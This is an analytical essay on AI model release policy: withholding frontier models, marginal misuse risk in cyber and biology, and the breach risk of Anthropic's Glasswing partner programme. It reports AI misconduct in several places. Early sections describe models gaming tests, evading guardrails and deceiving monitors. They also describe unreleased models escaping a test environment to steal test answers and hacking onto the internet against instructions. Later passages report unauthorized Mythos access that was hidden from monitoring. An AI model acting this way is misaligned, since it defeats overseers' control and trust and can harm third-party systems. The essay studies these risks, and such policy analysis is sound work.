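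The models in the Axios report seem to be dangerous even without a hostile user. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the sources' two main concerns were that training by rewards can teach models to game their tests and get around guardrails, and that the most advanced models give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, Patel has a good case that the companies should not let these models build their successors, even though his subset premise is not true in general. But releasing such a model would not correct its faults. The company should keep it out of AI research until those faults are corrected, whether or not it releases the model.

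Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 also show that a model kept inside a company can still have effects outside it. In one, a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails escaped from a test environment and broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, an unreleased model that OpenAI had told to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer notes that neither incident involved the versions available to the public. But the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the models, which Patel's rule would still allow, so the incidents support his view of the danger better than his remedy.

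AdamYedidia also makes a simpler argument, that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. This version does not need the subset premise. However, if the company starts using the model for research after the 90 days, the public will have been exposed to both risks. Releasing the model first helps if the release reveals something that would make the company reconsider, or if a company that cannot make a model safe enough to release has to give up using it for research.

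If a model is loyal but easily tricked, the rule would delay research that might have been safe. People who want slower progress, as AdamYedidia does, will readily accept that delay, unlike people who fear that China will catch up. The rule would also give every company a reason to rush its launches, since each extra week of testing before release would delay its research by a week.

### What Patel's rule would not prevent

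The rule restricts only the use of secret models to build their successors. A company could keep a model secret for years and use it for hacking, political strategy or running its own business. Several of the ways insiders could turn exclusive access into power require only uses like these. The rule would still limit how far ahead the company could get, because any model it used to help build new ones would already have to be public. To close the loophole completely, a law would have to cover all internal use except testing and safety work, which would burden companies much more.

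It is also unclear when two versions count as the same model. Patel accepts that the public version may have more safeguards, but versions can also differ in capability. The version of the 5.2 model that METR tested was better at AI research than the public one. If the law treated both as one model, a company could release the weaker version and use the stronger one to build its successor. Treating them as different models would require the company to give the public the research skills that Patel is willing to withhold from foreign adversaries.

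A company could also release a model in name only, at a price that hardly anyone would pay or with a limit of a few requests a day. A law would therefore need to define public access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, its author suggests testing whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, could use the model.

Amodei's version has a different loophole. It covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

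Patel's rule would be somewhat easier to enforce than Amodei's, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale, but only the company knows when it finished training. Under either rule, somebody would still have to check which models staff use for research. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company let them see enough of its work.

### Equal access for outside researchers

*Model access for third-parties* proposes "model access parity", which would give outside safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI turn out well nearly the same access to a company's models as its own staff have. A company could grant this without releasing a model to the public. The essay deliberately lists many possible recipients, including evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, university laboratories, charitable funders, and groups working on defences against cyberattacks and disease.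 The author adds that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. The essay leaves out the general public, rival developers and, for the most part, governments, although the author thinks public access would help against concentrated power.

The main argument for parity is that AI will soon do much of the work in safety research, so researchers with worse models will get much less done. The essay cites figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which the best internal model in February 2029 makes software research 84 times as productive, while a model three months older makes it only 9 times as productive. The author warns that these figures probably overstate the gap, because outside groups would do other kinds of work, in which AI helps less. The forecast situation may also never arise. If the forecast is even partly right, however, better access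 could help outside groups more than hiring ten times as many people, as the author suggests.

One commenter adds that most good safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, because nobody knows yet which company that will be. Even researchers at that company might lose access if its leaders restricted the best model to a small group.

The author expects non-release and delay to do the most to create unequal access, ahead of safeguards, price and the lack of tools for retraining a model. Several readers disagreed about the safeguards. One said that filters against hacking had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI. Another, who works at Forethought, said that Fable often blocked ordinary strategy work, such as reviewing documents. A METR employee wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring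 how well models do AI research. According to another reply, Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research. These are individual reports from the weeks around Fable 5's first release, and Anthropic says that its later filters block fewer requests. But they point to a conflict with Patel's proposal, because much safety research is AI research, and a public model that refuses such work would be of little use to people trying to make its successor safe.

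Outside researchers need a capable model with few refusals to speed up their own work. To study the model itself, they may also need to retrain it or examine its internal workings. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails to test, but permission to evaluate a model doesn't necessarily include permission to use it for other research.

Parity would give far fewer people access to a model than a public release would. The commenter who expects most safety researchers to be outside the leading company thinks the added risk could be small if, for example, one outsider had access for every five employees. But parity would also do less than a public release to prevent a concentration of power. Outside researchers might discover that a model was secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive and warn the public, but they could not give an opposition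 party or a foreign government the chief executive's strategic abilities. Forethought's proposal to share strategic capabilities with political parties and foreign governments addresses that danger more directly.

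## How wider release adds to the risk of misuse

How much a wider release adds to the risk of misuse depends on what attackers can already do. If a criminal can get the same help from a public model, access to a new one adds little risk.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what the same people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed it as the test for releasing a model in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about models whose weights anyone can download. It can be written as a difference:

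marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E stands for expected value, the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Both terms assume the same existing tools and defences, so harm that would have happened anyway cancels out.

Suppose 1,000 people will attempt a certain attack this year, 1% of them will succeed with the tools they have, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model's marginal risk is $20 million. But defenders can use the model too. If they stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the marginal risk falls to $5 million. If they stop three quarters, it falls to −$2.5 million, which means the release reduces expected harm. For most real threats, nobody knows any of these figures well.

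Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to identify the threat, describe how much of the harm already happens and list the existing defences. They should then give evidence that the model adds to the harm, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, given the models of the time, but considerable added risk from fake intimate images.

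The right comparison for an unreleased model is with the best public models, because people can already use those. Comparing it with a search engine would exaggerate what the release adds.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

Whether wider release increases misuse overall depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analyse this balance for the publication of AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, and most of their reasoning also applies to models. Publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders more if a good countermeasure exists and they can get it to everybody who needs it.

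Software security is well suited to publication because a programmer can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the same publication habits to all of AI. No patch can stop people from believing a forged video, and a new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a browser update.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also reached a mixed conclusion about open-weight models, whose weights are available for download. More people can find and fix faults in such a model, but more people can also exploit those faults or remove its safety features. CSET wrote this after a US executive order of October 2023 and analysed only the models of that time. It noted that some people who favoured opening those models might oppose opening later ones.

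### The evidence on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the institute's April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

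OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it began offering to approved customers in June, finished the same simulation in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in two. Ten attempts are too few to tell apart a model that succeeds twice and one that succeeds three times, but seven successes suggest a real improvement. OpenAI therefore had a model that could do at least as well as Mythos Preview on this test within about two months of Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

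Most of what is known about GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, comes from OpenAI's own tests. The largest published one, described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents first selected the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Within 12 hours, other agents had found 2,308 possible flaws there, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them. The run ended with working exploits for 948 separate flaws, and each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

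The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per exploit. A government or a rich criminal group could afford that, though it would also need people able to build such a system. These exploits work only for someone who already has an account or another foothold on the machine, so an attacker could use them to make a break-in worse but not to start one.

OpenAI also ran the same system with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 flaws, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). This comes close to the comparison that marginal risk requires, because it compares the new model with an older one in the same system. By this measure, GPT-6 Cyber adds 782 exploits. But an exploit causes no harm until someone uses it, and other people were finding some of the same flaws. By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, developers had already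 patched 61 of the 948, and 299 more were under public discussion. That leaves 588, the number that OpenAI calls previously unknown, according to the broadcaster CNA. So it seems that others had independently found more than a third of the flaws.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said that Firefox had already been tested with several generations of frontier models. Fixing every flaw one model can find therefore doesn't protect a program against the next model.

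Mozilla partly confirmed the Firefox result by rating the flaws and releasing fixes for many of them. The other results depend more on OpenAI's word, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. OpenAI did report errors in an early Linux run, in which the agents claimed 200 successful exploits but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits still worked, so the error would have mattered little to an attacker, but OpenAI added an independent check afterward.

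A test by the industrial security firm Dragos is more worrying because the target was physical equipment. Dragos gave one of OpenAI's restricted models access to a mock power plant and almost no other information. The model distinguished the industrial machinery from the ordinary office systems and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective relays. According to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*, Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, warned that attackers now need less skill to scout a target. However, a laboratory test gives little evidence of how often anyone would attack a real plant or whether its operators would notice.

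### Skill and permission

GPT-6 Cyber is only somewhat more skilled than Astra, the model OpenAI sells widely. On ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. For Astra, this rating means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

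The two models differ much more in which tasks they refuse. On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused all of them, even though it was tested as customers get it through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI set up that tier in August, it offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails.

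If OpenAI gave everyone GPT-6 Cyber, most of the added risk would come from removing restrictions on skills that Astra already largely has. A company deciding whether to release a model has to assess its safeguards as carefully as its abilities.

### The evidence on biology

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned each person access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, so the trial measured what the models added to the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each person was in.

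On the main outcome, completing the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly on any single task, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

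The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

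The models may still have helped, despite the null result. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the full sequence, so even if the models had doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably not have detected it. The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

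Those models are also well over a year old as of December 2026, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A model that reasons better or can detect mistakes in a photograph of an experiment might help more, but it might still help little, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. Because the trial studied novices, it does not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist, who makes fewer basic mistakes and can ask better questions.

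To estimate how much risk an unreleased model adds, researchers would have to give it to one group and the best public model to another. If the public model already provides most of the useful help, the new model might add very little, even if both groups did much better than people with only the internet.

The evidence is much more alarming in cyber than in biology, partly because software is easier to test. A computer can check thousands of exploits in a day, while a biology trial takes months and needs laboratories and volunteers. But the worst biological outcome is much worse than a stolen database, so a small increase in its probability could still account for most of the expected harm.

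### What safeguards can remove

Safeguards reduce marginal risk by making a model less useful to attackers than to other users. OpenAI uses the usual refusals, filters and monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber. It also checks whether the model's actions match what the user has permission to do, accepts requests only from approved networks by default, and limits help with actions that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

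The power to cut users off matters because a determined attacker can keep trying. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. Someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer cuts the user off after five attempts, the chance is about 5%. An attacker can open new accounts, so the protection also depends on how well the developer checks identities. An attack that needs many harmful answers is harder to complete than one that needs a single answer.

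These measures are imperfect, but they have improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Seven hours of work would deter many casual users, but probably not a state or a patient group with expert help.

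OpenAI has also tried to keep GPT-6 Cyber within the limits of an authorised test. In an evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, the model avoided an out-of-bounds service in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. This reduces accidents by honest users but does little against a malicious user, who may name a victim's network as the authorised target.

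With open weights, most of this protection disappears. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they train it further, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Evidence about a hosted model with filters is therefore a poor guide to the risk of publishing the same model's weights.

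### How much time withholding buys

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is one estimate of how long withholding a model delays attackers, since open-weight models are the hardest to keep from them.

Estimates of the lag differ with the measure and the date. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's trends report gave a range of four to eight months. None of these estimates suggests that withholding a model can keep a capability from attackers for many years.

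The figures are only a rough guide for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, because they are based on general benchmarks and open-weight developers may need longer to match a specialised hacking model. The lag is also usually measured from a closed model's public release. If a company withholds the model entirely, others can't train on its outputs and may take longer to catch up. The lag could also grow if the companies that publish weights stop doing so. But an attacker may not need the best open-weight model, and can also steal a model or try to misuse a hosted one.

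The benefit of withholding a model is roughly the harm avoided each month multiplied by the number of months before attackers catch up. In the invented example above, a release added $20 million of harm a year when defenders gained nothing from it, so a five-month delay would avoid about $8 million. If defenders could have used the model to prevent more harm than attackers caused with it, the delay would increase total harm. Companies therefore often give such models to approved organisations first.

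OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the time before attackers catch up as a "narrowing window to prepare". Software defenders can use this time to find flaws, write fixes and install them. OpenAI wrote a candidate patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws it found and, by early November, had sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, starting with the most serious. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the company now devotes significant computing power to finding and patching flaws in open-source software for free.

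Installing a patch is often the slowest step. A patch does nothing for a machine that hasn't received it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. A delay therefore protects quickly patched systems more than slowly patched ones. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a fix every month, as might happen with browsers, 12.5% are still vulnerable after three months and fewer than 1% after eight. If it takes six months to halve the number, as it might for power plants and other industrial equipment that operators rarely shut down, 71% are still vulnerable after three months and 40% after eight.

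Linux developers show signs of coping. In a kernel update on 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* also reports figures from Google showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws had more than doubled since the start of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers exploited had grown similarly. These figures do not show whether AI caused the attacks or whether better defences prevented others.

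In biology, a few months' delay in release helps defenders less. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers in that time, and governments could watch more closely for outbreaks, but developing new vaccines and building factories for them usually takes longer. Withholding a model that greatly helped people make pathogens might therefore be justified for as long as possible, even if defenders could do little with the extra time.

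### The rising baseline

The tools attackers already have keep improving, which weakens the case for withholding any particular model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on the company's hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. As public models improve, withholding an older model protects people less, while defenders without access still can't use it.

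AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, takes this objection further. It says there is little evidence that open models materially raise catastrophic risk above the baseline, partly because banks, security firms and suppliers of dangerous materials have their own defences. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if there is evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. But it accepts that closed access measurably lowers some risks. The commentary was published in August 2025, before the results for Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now hard to defend for hacking.

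Özcan and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake when nobody can recall the weights. Their reply is strongest for open weights and for pathogens. A company can release a hosted model cautiously, watch for misuse and restrict it again, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened.

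Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase, because the baseline rises partly as a result of earlier releases. If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10%, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every company can truthfully say that its own model added little. A regulator could account for this by also comparing each new model with the baseline on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. A company could not use that comparison to decide whether withholding its own model would help, but it would help everyone judge how quickly defences need to improve.

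## The added risk from giving vetted organisations early access

Each additional organisation given early access to a restricted model can use it to repair more software, but also adds employees, accounts and suppliers through which an attacker could gain access to it. The main case so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview.

### What the partners received

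Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced Glasswing with 12 launch partners, including itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that these organisations could scan open-source code as well as their own systems.

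Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners had hosted access through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could use the model only for defensive security work, such as looking for flaws in their software, writing patches and attacking their own systems to test them. Anthropic's usual rules still applied, and its filters against chemical and biological weapons stayed on. But Anthropic wrote in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Protection against malicious hacking therefore depended mostly on limiting who had access to the model.

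On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement does not list those requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. Later that month, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners first.

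### How a partner's access could lead to harm

A dishonest employee is hard to spot because the permitted work looks like an attacker's. Partners want their staff to find serious flaws and prove they are real, and someone who plans to sell a flaw can do the same work and then not report it. Anthropic's records would show what the employee asked the model, but not what the employee did with the answer. The employer is better placed to notice, for instance by comparing the flaws the model found with those staff reported. A skilled engineer with access to the source code could also find and sell flaws without Mythos, so the model adds most to what less skilled insiders can do.

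An outsider could instead steal an employee's password, or the digital key that a partner's software uses to reach the model, and gain a vetted organisation's permissions without being vetted. This is somewhat easier to detect, because the thief will probably use the model on software that the partner has no reason to examine. A large search for flaws is also expensive, so somebody at the partner might notice the bill, though perhaps not while the partner is spending free credits.

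Detecting misuse depends on keeping records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the rules as of November 2026. By default, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is preparing a system that would monitor prompts and answers stored on a customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some approved security customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. Security firms have good reasons to want this because they handle their clients' secrets, but if someone broke into one of their accounts, Anthropic would have much less data to investigate.

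Contractors add people whom neither the developer nor the partner may have checked closely. They can also do harm by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment gave them internet access.

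An attacker who steals a list of the flaws a model has found may not need the model. The list stays useful until somebody fixes the flaws. Partners hold such lists for their own software, and Anthropic and the six security firms that check its findings hold them for open-source software. Anthropic publishes only a hash of each undisclosed finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but anyone can later verify that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash.

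If flaws are kept secret, the people who could fix them may not hear about them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, the first partner agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May so that partners could share findings with affected companies, governments and the public. Wider sharing speeds up repairs, but it also means more people know about a flaw before it is fixed.

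Partners could also save the model's answers and use them for distillation. Several launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, develop their own AI models. A partner that scans millions of lines of code legitimately produces a huge amount of output, so Anthropic can't treat volume alone as a warning sign. But a large company that copied the model would risk losing its access and being sued, and training a useful copy takes time. A stolen account is the more immediate misuse danger in the first few months.

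### The people who got in without permission

On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg broke the story, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises for Fortune in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Using that person's access, the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of this knowledge came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in training AI. The group still had access about two weeks after the announcement.

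Anthropic has not confirmed all of this. It told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. It also said it had found no evidence of any impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The group reportedly did no hacking with the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group's members stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Monitoring therefore seems to have discouraged the most dangerous uses, although it apparently did not detect the group for two weeks. An attacker who needed the model for only one operation would have less reason to be careful.

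David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each added company made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had done so.

Lindner's general point is sound, but this incident is an imperfect example. The contractor worked for Anthropic, not for a Glasswing partner, so the group might have found a way in even if Anthropic had shared the model with nobody. The incident is better evidence of leaks through a developer's own suppliers than of leaks through partners. Still, if one contractor's login and a good guess were enough to reach the model, it would be rash to assume that partners almost never suffer breaches.

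### How the chance of a breach grows

Nobody has published a breach rate for partners of this kind, so the rates below are invented. If each of N partners has a yearly chance p of a breach, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach among 50 partners is about 22% (1 − 0.995^50). With 200 partners, it rises to 63%. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed 0.5% rate.

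| Yearly chance per partner | At least one breach, 50 partners | At least one breach, 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. If each partner gives the model to 100 people, a rate of 0.5% means one person in 20,000 causes a breach each year. That rate may be too low for a large company with many suppliers.

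These figures greatly overstate the chance of serious harm, because they count every breach equally. They would include the Discord group, which reportedly used its access to make websites. To do serious damage, an intruder must intend an attack and get what they need before the developer cuts them off. Suppose one breach in ten involves someone planning a serious attack, and Anthropic stops three quarters of those people in time. With 200 partners, each with a 0.5% chance of a breach per year, the expected number of serious cases is 200 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years.

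If partners held copies of the weights instead, Anthropic could not revoke anyone's access. The same figures would then imply one serious case every ten years, and even that estimate is too low, because a thief could pass copies of the weights to any number of other attackers.

The added risk also shrinks as other models catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If the head start lasts six months, the chance of at least one breach among 200 partners during that time is about 39%, compared with 63% over a full year.

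The formula also assumes that breaches at different partners are independent, which is probably wrong because partners reach the model through the same four services and may share suppliers. The Discord case shows how one failure can lead to another. According to Tom's Hardware, hackers got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, and data from Mercor then helped a different group find Mythos.

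Linked failures make breaches less frequent than the formula implies, but larger. Suppose each partner's 0.5% annual risk consists of a 0.4% chance of its own breach and a 0.1% chance of a shared failure that exposes all the partners at once. The chance of at least one breach among 200 partners in a year falls from 63% to 55%. The expected number of breached partners stays at about one a year, but about once in a thousand years on average, all 200 would be exposed together. Anthropic would then have to shut out every defender to stop the intruders. A breach can also make later ones less likely, because the developer can respond by tightening security for everyone.

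### What the defenders gained

Within about a month, the partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

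Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, and argued that fuller details would endanger users who had not yet installed patches. It publishes such figures for the open-source software that it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first of these figures in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

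| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source programs, had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws patched is probably higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. In November the company stopped counting reports that duplicated its own earlier ones, which may explain part of the improvement since May.

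Critics think the programme has achieved little. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, commenting on the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's results are evidence against his view of Mythos, but they are not conclusive because Mozilla did not run a controlled comparison on the same code.

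VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 candidates with 217 fixes, a rate of 0.6%. Its author, Patrick Garrity, took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than the 629 on the dashboard. He had pointed out a similar mismatch in September. Anthropic's numbers need a clearer explanation, but 0.6% is a misleading measure of how well maintainers are coping, because Anthropic had not reported most of the candidates to them.

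Garrity also seems to misread a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity has better evidence for his worry in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), where he counts 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had evidently found those, and attackers could do the same. In an earlier post, VulnCheck asks how many of the flaws in the backlog attackers will exploit before Anthropic gets to them.

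Many of the findings are also less serious than they first appear. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes previously reported bugs and bugs that maintainers will not fix.

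The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check reports and write patches. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some maintainers had already asked it in the spring to send reports more slowly. In response, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives more of the work to maintainers, who are already short of time.

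Most of this criticism concerns Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code, which it could have done without giving partners access to Mythos. The low patch rate is therefore weak evidence of whether sharing the model was worthwhile. Partners can fix their own products, as Mozilla did, without waiting for a volunteer, and many would not hand their private source code to Anthropic to scan. But they could have achieved some of this with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The gain from early access to Mythos is limited to the flaws partners fixed that public models would not have found in time.

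Nobody knows how many attacks those extra repairs prevented. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two of them that attackers have used. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It might also mean the patches came in time, and attackers never use most published flaws anyway.

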